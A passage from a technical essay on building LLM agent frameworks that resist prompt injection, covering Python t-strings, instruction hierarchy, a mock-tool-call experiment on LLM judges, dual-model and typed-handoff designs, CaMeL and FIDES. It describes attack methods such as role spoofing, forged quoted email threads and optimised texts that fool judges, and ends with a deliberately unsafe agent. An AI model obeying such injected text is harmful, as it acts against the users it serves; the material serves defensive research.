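Finally, a safe default protects an application only while it uses the framework. In a GitHub discussion, *Semantic Kernel prompt template syntax*, an early adopter says they had used these templates in many agents, partly for the built-in injection protection. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework had no direct equivalent, and the closest replacement was ordinary string interpolation, which inserts values into text without encoding them. If the developer passes the finished string as one user message and no parser looks for tags in it, a customer can't use tags to forge a role. But if the string also contains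 the agent's instructions, it has the same flaw as the shop's system message that included the customer's notes.

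## Prompt interfaces that keep instructions and data apart

With Semantic Kernel's encoding, the developer has to choose the message. A library could choose it automatically if it could distinguish the text the developer wrote from the text the program inserts. Python 3.14 added a kind of string that keeps the two separate.

### Python's template strings

Many Python programmers build text with f-strings, which insert values in curly brackets and immediately produce an ordinary string. Changing the `f` to a `t` makes a template string, or t-string, which produces a `Template` object instead:

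```python
email = "Where is my parcel?"

f"Summarise this email: {email}"
# 'Summarise this email: Where is my parcel?'

prompt = t"Summarise this email: {email}"
prompt.strings    # ('Summarise this email: ', '')
prompt.values     # ('Where is my parcel?',)
```

The fixed text and the inserted value stay apart until a library combines them. According to Python's *string.templatelib* documentation, the `Template` object also keeps the expression that produced each value, here `email`. There is no standard way to turn a `Template` into finished text, so each library defines how it handles the values.

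*PEP 750* (Baker, van Rossum and colleagues, 2024) proposed t-strings partly because careless use of f-strings leads to SQL injection and cross-site scripting. A reader commenting under Edge's *A revamped Python string-formatting proposal* (2025) points out that a library that receives only the finished string can't separate the inserted values from the text around them.

Python also refuses to join a `Template` to an ordinary string. The shop's developer wrote the customer's notes into the system message with a plus sign, and the same line with a t-string stops the program:

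```python
t"You work for a shop's support desk. " + notes                # TypeError

t"You work for a shop's support desk. " + Template(notes)      # fixed text
t"You work for a shop's support desk. " + Template(
    Interpolation(notes, "notes"))                             # inserted value
```

The error is useful because it exposes a mistake that previously had no visible effect. But Python's documentation lists both repairs, and the shorter one is wrong for a customer's notes because it records them as fixed text, as though the developer had written them. A hurried developer, or a coding assistant trying to clear the error, could easily choose it.

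A `Template` is a separate type at runtime, while `LiteralString` only works with a type checker. But a `Template` gives a weaker assurance about the fixed text, because `Template(...)` accepts any string.

### A summarising call that rejects ordinary strings

A library could use t-strings to choose the chat roles itself. This example puts the fixed text in a system message and each inserted value in a user message:

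```python
def summarise(prompt):
    if not isinstance(prompt, Template):
        raise TypeError("summarise() needs a t-string")
    instructions, data = "", []
    for part in prompt:
        if isinstance(part, str):
            instructions += part
        else:
            data.append(user(str(part.value)))
            instructions += f"[message {len(data)}]"
    return call_model([system(instructions), *data])

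summarise(t"Summarise this email in one sentence: {email}")   # accepted
summarise(f"Summarise this email in one sentence: {email}")   # TypeError
```

In the first call, the system message contains an instruction to summarize "[message 1]", and the email follows in a user message. The developer never chooses a role for the email, so they can't choose the wrong one. The second call fails before any text reaches the model.

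The library's maintainers might want to accept ordinary strings as well, perhaps for programs written before Python 3.14. Two lines in place of the error would do it:

```python
    if isinstance(prompt, str):
        prompt = Template(prompt)
```

Both calls now run and summarize a harmless email well. But the f-string has already mixed the email with the instruction, and `Template(prompt)` treats the whole string as fixed text. The customer's words end up in the system message because the developer typed `f` instead of `t`. This design is worse than one that puts every string in a user message.

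If the maintainers have to accept strings, they could treat the whole string as an inserted value. The developer's instructions would then lose their system role, and the model might follow them less reliably, but no customer's text would gain that role by accident.

Prompts stored in files or databases present a similar problem. Baker and colleagues describe a helper, `from_format`, that converts such text into a `Template`. Using it is reasonable if only developers can edit the prompts, but it will record anything customers write in them as fixed text.

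The documentation for LangChain in Elixir, another programming language, forbids untrusted templates because a template can run code, which is also the reason for LangChain's jinja2 warning. In a LangChain security advisory reproduced by the security company Miggo, an example with a fixed template and a slot for the user's question carries the comment "SAFE". The example is safe from attacks on the template engine, but the question can still contain an instruction to the model.

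### What existing prompt libraries check

Many interfaces that check prompts or model output don't check where text came from. Python's `format` raises an error if a named slot has no value, and OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments fit a schema. Neither check distinguishes a stranger's email from the developer's own words. Semantic Kernel comes closer by letting developers mark a variable as trusted, but the mark only controls encoding.

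t-prompts is a small library built on t-strings. Its `prompt` function accepts only a `Template` and records the expression behind each value and the value's position in the finished text. The library's *Architecture & Implementation Plan* gives tracing and debugging as the purpose. For example, a developer can look up which value produced the 200th character of a prompt. But the library renders everything as one string, so the model doesn't benefit from the record unless the developer writes more code.

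The library's first example also shows that an inserted value is not always untrusted. It inserts the developer's own instruction, "Always answer politely", into the template `Obey {instructions}`. The `summarise` function above would put that instruction in a user message with the customers' text. Developers can avoid this by writing the instruction as its own t-string before inserting it, provided the library processes nested templates in the same way. This seems better than a "trusted" setting, because the developer doesn't have to vouch for a string.

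*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway program that sits between the application and the model. The gateway represents a prompt as a list of segments, each with its text, role, priority and source.

| Interface | What it checks or records | Whether it can identify the developer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `format` | a value for every named slot | no |
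| OpenAI's strict mode | the form of the model's arguments | no |
| Semantic Kernel's templates | whether to encode each variable | only until it fills the template |
| t-prompts | each value's expression and position | yes, apart from instructions inserted as values |
| Alam and colleagues' gateway | each segment's role, priority and source | yes, if the application keeps the segments separate |

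### Roles and trained channels

Once a library has separated instructions from data, it has to pass both to the model. The simplest way is to put them in two different chat roles, as in `summarise`. This helps only to the extent that the model was trained to give the roles different authority.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed such training under the name "instruction hierarchy". When instructions conflict, the model should follow the system message over the user and the user over a tool result. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), they made a model more robust by fine-tuning it on invented conflicts. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data has a similar effect, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always obeys the system message.

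Models tend to follow the instruction hierarchy, but they sometimes fail to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give a user's request too much weight. Attackers can also exploit the hierarchy through what *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) calls role spoofing, in which a web page imitates a message from the user and the model gives it the user's authority.

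StruQ, from about the same time as the instruction hierarchy, trained models to expect instructions and data in separate channels, with reserved markers between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* that half the training examples were normal, and the other half had an injected instruction in the data channel and a correct answer that ignored it. A later method, SecAlign, trained models to prefer the answer that ignores the injection.

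Chen and colleagues used StruQ's training data to train five special tokens that a developer can place before the prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. On their largest benchmark, with over 31,000 samples, simple attacks then succeeded 0.24% of the time, about as rarely as against specially trained models. Attacks optimised by computer for the particular model still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2% without the tokens. Such attacks usually require access to the model's internals, so they are a greater threat to open models. Developers have to choose to add the tokens, although a framework could add them automatically whenever a prompt contains an inserted value.

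More recent work changes the model so that it no longer depends on role markers in the text. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) have the application label every token with a number: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted text, and 3 for untrusted text.

The labels affect attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model normally computes a score from the content of two tokens. This design adds a term that depends only on their labels:

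score = (content score) + *B*(label of the reading token, label of the token it reads)

The second stage of training adjusts *B*, which starts at a large negative number, −δ, when a token in the model's output or the user's text attends to an untrusted token, and at zero for every other pair of tokens. Subtracting δ from a score multiplies the untrusted token's weight by *e*^−δ, before the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. If δ were 5, for example, the weight would fall to about 0.7% of its original value before rescaling.

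The reported attack success rates were near zero on four datasets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17% to 33% of the time against one of the models, Llama 3 8B. The modified models also did about as well as the originals on general instructions.

However, the training examples make the task easier than it would be for the shop. The researchers inserted an attack into an otherwise trusted document and labelled only the attack as untrusted. The shop doesn't know which sentence of an email is an attack, so it would have to label the whole email 3. A model trained to pay very little attention to text with that label might not be able to summarise the email, and the test with general instructions doesn't measure whether it can. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

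A t-string library could easily supply these labels, because t-strings keep fixed text separate from the values the program inserts. But most developers use models through a company's service and can send only the roles that the service supports.

### An experiment with mock tool calls

Tool results have the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives them "no authority". This suggests a technique that needs no new training, in which the library inserts a tool call that the model never made and presents the untrusted text as the call's result.

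In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this in May 2026, expecting it to help. They had models judge other models' answers, which are untrusted text and may be written to manipulate the judge. The three tasks were to mark a school maths answer right or wrong, score an answer from 1 to 10, and choose the better of two answers.

They arranged each prompt in five ways:

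- everything in one user message
- the judge's instructions in a system message and the answer in a user message
- the same instructions, with the answer in a mock tool result
- the second arrangement with a warning not to trust the answer
- the third arrangement with a similar warning

To attack each arrangement equally hard, they had another model propose an attack text, try it on 20 questions and revise it based on the results, for seven rounds. They ran 18 such searches for every combination of task, judge and arrangement, then tried the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. An attack had to use the same text for every question.

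The table shows the average share of maths questions on which the attack got a "correct" verdict without a solution.

| Judge | System and user | Mock tool | System and user, with warning | Mock tool, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
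| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Across all three tasks, Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons between an arrangement with a mock tool and one without. The mock tool was clearly worse in 29 and clearly better in one, which was Gemma on the maths task with the warning. The other 30 were inconclusive. The most striking result was for GPT-5.4, where the warning almost eliminated successful attacks in a user message but had no effect on those in a tool result.

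The problem is less general than the count suggests. Seventeen of the 29 bad results came from the maths task, and nine came from Qwen3 8B, the weakest judge, which did worse with the mock tool in every comparison. On the task with two answers, the mock tool also changed that model's verdicts on ordinary answers, so the attacks don't account for all of the difference there. The evidence that mock tools make judging less safe is strong for marking maths answers and patchy elsewhere, and there is almost no evidence that they help.

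Gros and Gleave suggest a plausible explanation. The successful attacks often included a claim that an earlier check had already confirmed the answer. In training, tool results such as search results and program output are usually true, so a model may learn to treat them as true even while it learns not to follow instructions in them. A chat role therefore indicates both where text came from and how far to trust it, and these two meanings conflict for a mock tool result.

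Experiments by Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking mostly from the style of the text. Text written like a user's message still registered mainly as a user's even inside a tool result.

The experiment is only a limited guide to agents. An attack on the judge succeeds if the judge accepts a false claim, whereas an attack on the shop's agent has to make it follow an instruction to act. In the SecAlign paper's earlier test of a similar arrangement with GPT-4o mini, simple injected instructions succeeded only 1% of the time. Gros and Gleave mostly used the models' default settings, and when they gave GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason, the success rate of the mock-tool attacks on maths fell from 97% to 27%. All seven models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

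Even so, a framework that had adopted mock tools because of the Model Spec would have made some applications easier to attack. This is a good reason to separate instructions from data in the interface and let the library choose the roles. If every call looks like `summarise(t"...")`, the maintainers can test several arrangements of roles and change the library when models change, without asking developers to rewrite their prompts. Gros and Gleave sketch a similar use of t-strings for when models have a reliable way to receive untrusted text.

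### The case against the analogy with SQL

A call like `summarise(t"...{email}")` looks very much like a parameterised query, and some security experts consider that resemblance dangerous. David C makes this argument for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles queries and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

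On this view, role labels, StruQ's channels and the instruction hierarchy are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. They can make each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying until one works.

The practical danger is that these interfaces can give developers false confidence. David C reports that many people with web security experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection. A developer who has seen an f-string fail with a `TypeError` might reasonably think that the version with a `t` is safe, and then give the agent a tool for issuing refunds. The same developer might have been more careful with an openly unsafe interface. No experiment has measured how often this happens, but in the Python encryption study, simpler libraries did not significantly reduce developers' false confidence in insecure code.

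Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to the goal itself of separating instructions from data, because an agent sometimes has to act on what an email says. For example, the email may say that the department head has approved a travel refund.

A short proof supports their argument that stricter rules also block legitimate actions. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and forged in the other. Whatever its policy, the agent must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out a share *p* of the forged requests and blocks a share 1 − *p* of the real ones. These two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

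They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters before and after SecAlign training. They asked each version, acting as an email assistant, only to summarise emails that invited it to send a reply. When an email claimed that someone had authorised the reply, the original model sent one 54% of the time and the SecAlign version 88%. On a separate set of emails with injected instructions, neither version obeyed, but the SecAlign version reported only 55% of the injections to the user, compared with 90% for the original. Training the model to resist instructions in data evidently did not teach it what the user had permitted.

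The proof doesn't establish that identical-looking situations will always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can check, for example by asking the user or consulting company records. They also accept that separation is justified for simple uses such as summarising an email, where the agent should describe the request for a refund and never carry it out.

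The objection is correct about what reaches the model, and t-strings don't change that.

### What a framework can do with the record

A framework can still act on the difference between instructions and data outside the model, in ordinary code. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, which limits what the system can do regardless of what the model produces. He cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

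A framework can apply this rule only if it knows that someone else's text is in the prompt. If the developer passes a finished string, it doesn't. A t-string provides enough information for a crude version:

```python
tools = [orders_of(customer)]      # this customer's orders only
if not prompt.values:              # no inserted text
    tools.append(issue_refund)
```

The shop's agent has no refund tool while a customer's email is in the prompt, so the email can't cause a refund even if it completely misleads the model. The agent can still look up that customer's orders, which the customer is allowed to see anyway.

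The rule has to cover the whole conversation, including tool results and the model's own replies, since a reply written after the model reads a hostile email may repeat the email's instructions. Neither tool results nor replies pass through a t-string, so the framework has to record their origin itself.

A record of origin would also have helped against the most effective attack that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found. An attacking model rewrote emails until Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that the user had not authorised. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The attacking model's most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user in a quoted thread. Claude treated the forgery as genuine, but a framework that had received the whole thread as one inserted value would have a record that none of it came directly from the user,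 and could refuse to count anything in it as permission.

The drawback is that it would also refuse genuine forwarded approvals. The framework could avoid some of these refusals by asking the user to confirm, which gives the agent evidence that the email alone can't provide. Stricter systems also lose some usefulness, as Chen and colleagues note about CaMeL, which works out the permitted steps from trusted instructions before handling untrusted data. The simple rule above is also stricter than necessary, because inserting even the shop's own name would remove the refund tool. Developers annoyed by this might wrap values in `Template(...)`, which would restore the tool but remove the protection.

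Using the record to filter text is less promising. Alam and colleagues' gateway searches the less trusted segments for suspicious phrases and imitation role labels, then removes the labels or blocks the request. In their test, it caught all 100 attacks and stopped none of the 50 harmless requests, with a typical delay of 0.04 milliseconds. But they wrote the test themselves, many of the attacks presumably used the kinds of phrase the gateway looks for, and they measured only what it intercepted, not whether the attacks would have worked on a model. David C warns against relying on lists of suspicious phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

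The record is more dependable for logging and audits, which don't require anyone to recognise an attack in advance. David C advises developers to log the model's input, output and tool calls, and to watch for failed calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. If the log also stores the source of each piece of text, an investigator who finds an unexpected refund request can see which emails and web pages were in the prompt. The log can't prove which of them caused the request, because the model's output depends on all the text at once, but it narrows the search and lets the company find other conversations that contained the same page.

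Similarly, before anything goes wrong, reviewers of a program that uses only `summarise` can search for `Template(` and `from_format` to find the places where text from outside the source code could become an instruction. They would still have to consider what the agent may do after reading an email, and whether it needs the full text or only a detail such as an order number.

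## Passing untrusted content as numbers and fixed choices

If the shop's agent needs only an order number from an email, one model can read the email and pass only the number to a second model that controls the tools. This keeps the email's text away from the second model, whereas chat roles and t-strings only mark the text as data.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant in this way. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, passes values between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

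1. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email, but the privileged model sees only the name `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model outputs a request for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model outputs a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary before the user sees it.

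The quarantined model reads untrusted content, and the privileged model calls tools. The privileged model can pass on `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` but can't read their contents. A hostile email can therefore corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this design among six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The patterns differ in how much influence they leave an attacker.

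| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | the action it picks, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | the model commits to a list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | the contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as true or false | the value for its own document |
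| Two models | the acting model handles sealed values | the contents of those values |
| Code, then execute | the model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | the values the program passes to tools |
| Context minimisation | the application removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | the database query made from those words |

### When the action depends on the text

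The two-model pattern works for a request like "summarise my latest emails and send the summary to Anna", because the agent takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. It fails for "if one of my emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the acting model receives only `$VAR1` and can't determine whether to create an event.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues call the second kind of task data dependent. They sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents' resistance to prompt injection. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

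Agents cannot do some jobs without the untrusted content. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 232 bug reports about open-source software. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs. When the acting model received nothing from the report, it fixed none, because it had to guess what was wrong with a large body of code.

Willison had allowed one exception, for a reading model that only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the model's output is one of those categories and then safely show it to the acting model.

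### Four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extended this exception into a general method. The reading model may show the acting model only:

- integers
- floating-point numbers, such as 3.5
- booleans (true or false)
- choices from a fixed list that the developer has written

The reading model can return several of these values together in a record, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. Any free text must remain a sealed value. Most model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema, so even a reading model that an attacker has completely misled can't add a sentence of its own.

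In their bug-fixing agent, the reading model receives a bug report, which anyone on GitHub could have written, and examines a copy of the code. It then returns a handoff like this one, with invented values:

```python
{"bug_category": "off-by-one bug",
 "fix_scope": "small localized fix",
 "code_regions": [{"file_index": 212,
                   "role": "suspected to contain the bug",
                   "start_line": 88, "end_line": 97}]}
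```

The handoff identifies the file by number because a file name is text. An ordinary program looks up the number in a list of the project's files and gives the acting model the real name. The bug's category comes from a list of about 50.

A category and some line numbers leave out a lot, so a planning model writes three possible repair plans using only the handoff and a clean copy of the code. A judging model that has read the bug report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. The acting model then makes the repair. An attacker who controls the judge can choose among the plans but can't write one.

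Their shopping agent looks for products in a simulated online store. The reading model turns each customer review into two integer scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

The third agent arranges meetings by email. Its reading model converts the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots, and the meeting's description goes into the calendar as a sealed value.

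Jacob and colleagues compared each agent with an unprotected version. They measured task success without an attack.

| Agent | Model | Task success, unprotected | Task success, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 requests) | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings (100 pairs of people) | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
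| Bug fixing (180 reports) | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks told the shopping agent to leave the page of the product it wanted, the meetings agent to reveal the user's calendar, and the bug-fixing agent to create an unrelated file. Each attack used one fixed text, which would be a weak test of a model's resistance, but the zeros are more convincing here because the acting model never received the text.

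Protection made no clear difference to task success in shopping or meetings, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate fell by about a third, from 68.3% to 45%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the bug report's natural language, which often matters in real repairs. They note that 45% is close to the 48% that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved without protection, but developers still have a reason to leave the protection out, since doing so gives them the higher rate.

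### What a false number can do

An attacker can't inject an instruction through a handoff because they can't choose any of its words. Each review has only 121 possible pairs of scores (11 × 11), none of which is an instruction. Costa and colleagues similarly rank data types by how much information each can carry. A boolean limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit.

An integer with no maximum can be long enough to encode a sentence. The acting model is unlikely to decode it, but setting a range removes the possibility. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

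The scores can still be false. A hostile review might contain an instruction to the reading model to return 10 for both, or it might contain convincing false claims about the product. Suppose a kettle has five honest reviews with support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. One hostile review with a score of 10 raises the median only from 3 to 3.5, but six of them raise it to 10. The acting model may then buy a bad kettle without receiving any instruction from the attacker.

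Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee. Their shopping test provides little evidence about it because the hostile review contained an instruction to leave the page rather than a request for a particular score.

Reading each review separately helps, because a hostile review can then affect only its own scores rather than those of every review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same separation for an agent that looks for invoices. A malicious file can still be marked as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by submitting an actual invoice.

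False values can do more damage in the bug-fixing agent. A hostile report could lead the reading model to select the file that checks passwords and the category "incorrect conditional logic". The acting model might then weaken a check that was correct. Jacob and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent created the unrelated file, so their test would have missed this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out more generally that hostile data can do harm even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for example through a tool's arguments.

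The guarantee also covers only text that goes through the reading model. The shopping agent's acting model still reads the product description directly. In an online marketplace, the seller writes that description and could put an instruction in it.

### The temptation to add a string

A review might mention that the kettle leaks after a month, which two scores can't convey. In a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library for describing data, a developer can fix this with one line:

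```python
class ReviewHandoff(BaseModel):
    support: int = Field(ge=0, le=10)
    relevance: int = Field(ge=0, le=10)
    summary: str                          # free text again
```

The program still runs, and the agent immediately becomes more helpful. But a hostile reviewer can now send the acting model a whole paragraph in output that still fits the schema.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) split the OpenClaw agent into a reading half and an acting half, with the reading half passing summaries to the acting half as JSON. The injected content reached the summaries in 63.7% of cases. According to the paper, the JSON format still kept the acting half from carrying out the injected instructions, but a later attack might get around this protection.

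A safer change would be to add a fixed list of common faults, such as leaks, noise and late delivery. This works for problems the developer can anticipate. If the agent only has to show a summary to the user, a sealed value is enough.

As a compromise for tasks that need more than numbers and fixed choices, Hu and colleagues let the reading model send the acting model short hints in ordinary English, limited to 100 characters in the bug-fixing test. Another model checked each hint for signs of an attack. With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as without protection, but cost roughly twice as much to run.

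None of the simple attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues designed a stronger one, using a computer search to find persuasive hints and a bug report that made the reading model copy them. This attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When they ran those 11 cases five more times each, none succeeded, so the original successes seem to have been partly chance. But an attacker who can submit many bug reports needs only one success. They also acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

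The results suggest that allowing a little free text can restore most of the performance the bug-fixing agent lost, but the system then relies again on a model to resist an attack. The two studies used different agents and different selections of bugs, so the gap between 45% and 62.5% is only a rough measure of the benefit.

### Following data through a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, deals with a weakness in sealed values. Willison illustrates it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". An acting model might write this program, where `reader` calls the reading model:

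```python
notes = get_meeting_notes()
address = reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
document = find_file(reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes))
send_email(address, document)
```

The program is fixed before any model reads the notes, so a hostile note can't add a step. But it can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the document there.

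*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it. A special interpreter runs the program and updates these records at each step. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter can check whether the recipient may read the document and block the call if not. Whoever sets up the system has to write the policy for this check.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured the drawbacks of CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They applied it to each agent in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They tested industrial tasks, which involved looking up equipment data, and everyday tasks from AgentDojo, which they divided among several agents.

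| Model | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, CaMeL | Everyday tasks, no CaMeL | Everyday tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5's everyday figures leave out the 52 of 97 tasks it refused. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally lose less. This fits the everyday tasks fairly well, but Fable 5 lost 21 points on the industrial tasks, more than GPT-4.1. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies on where data may go, and real policies would probably block some legitimate actions too.

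In a single-agent test, Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it. They allowed it fewer retries than usual, which accounts for about four percentage points of the drop.

Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the model had to write its whole program before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool returned its result.

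CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes came from text passing between agents, as in the first of these calls:

```python
notify_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")

notify_agent(message="Send the summary to Julie.",
             variables={"summary": summary})
```

In the first call, the summary becomes part of the other agent's instructions, which that agent uses to plan its own program, so a hostile sentence in the summary can add a step. The second call comes from an improved version of CaMeL, which keeps the summary sealed and rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but GPT-5.5's success rate on the everyday tasks fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

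### Labels and human approval

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also tracks where data came from, but it lets the acting model change its plan. Each value is labeled trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted. The acting model can open a sealed value if it needs the contents, but from then on its output counts as untrusted, so FIDES blocks actions such as bank transfers unless a person approves them.

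FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. A policy could then accept a boolean from an email but reject a string from the same email. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature, so the evidence for restricted types comes mainly from Jacob and colleagues.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that an evaluation should count how often an agent has to ask for approval as well as how many tasks it completes. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, adds two things to FIDES. The model can see which actions need trusted data, and it can ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

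| Agent | Tasks completed | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. But with the older GPT-4o, it cost an estimated 3.9 to 6.3 US cents a task, about four to ten times as much as a simple agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

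Their figures depend on people approving legitimate actions and stopping attacks. Willison doubts that people will do this reliably, because users who see many requests learn to click "OK" without reading. Fewer requests should help, but each one may matter more. If a user approves a hostile email as trusted, the email no longer causes PRUDENTIA to restrict the agent's actions.

The labels may also have been unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

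### How much a framework could supply

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant much harder to build. A single mistake that lets text through to the acting model would undo the protection. This is a good reason to put the difficult parts in a framework, where experts can write and test them once. A developer might then need only one call:

```python
scores = read_untrusted(review, returns=ReviewHandoff)
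```

The framework would run the reading model without tools and force its output to fit the schema. It could also turn every string field into a sealed value, which the acting model can't read. If a developer added `summary: str`, the agent could still show the summary to the user. Letting the acting model read the text would require a separate setting, which a reviewer could search for.

The framework can't easily know which fields a task needs. Jacob and colleagues say that choosing them is non-trivial, and their bug-fixing handoff needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs. Maintainers could publish tested schemas for common jobs, such as reading reviews or meeting requests. FIDES offers more flexibility by letting the acting model write the schema. This is safe as long as untrusted text hasn't yet influenced the model, but nobody has shown that models choose good fields.

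The hints that Hu and colleagues tested need no schema, so a framework could add them to an existing agent with little work from the developer. However, they offer the weakest protection of these methods.

A framework could supply the interpreter, the labels and the sealed values that CaMeL and FIDES use. Costa and colleagues used general-purpose wrappers to label the results of many tools, and a framework could label every result untrusted by default. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the model writes its program before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both their benchmarks. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

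The developer still has to specify who may read each document and which tools can do harm. A framework can't reliably determine from the name `update_record` whether the function corrects a spelling mistake or changes a bank account number. It could require approval for every tool the developer hasn't classified, but this would produce many unnecessary requests at first.

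## One agent written against two interfaces

Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle whole support tickets. Customers log in and type a ticket into a form, and the agent looks up orders, issues refunds and writes a reply. The developer could build this agent conventionally, from strings and a list of functions, or with a stricter interface that has several of the protections described so far. Both programs below are simplified, and the stricter interface is invented.

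### The conventional version

```python
@tool
def find_orders(condition: str):
    """Find orders that match an SQL condition."""
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE " + condition)

@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: int, account_id: int, amount: float):
    """Refund an order as credit to a customer's account."""
    return payments.credit(account_id, amount, order_id)

@tool
def change_address(account_id: int, address: str): ...

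def handle(ticket, customer):
    return run_agent(
        instructions=f"You work for a shop's support desk. Help "
                     f"{customer.name} with this ticket: {ticket}",
        tools=[find_orders, issue_refund, change_address])
```

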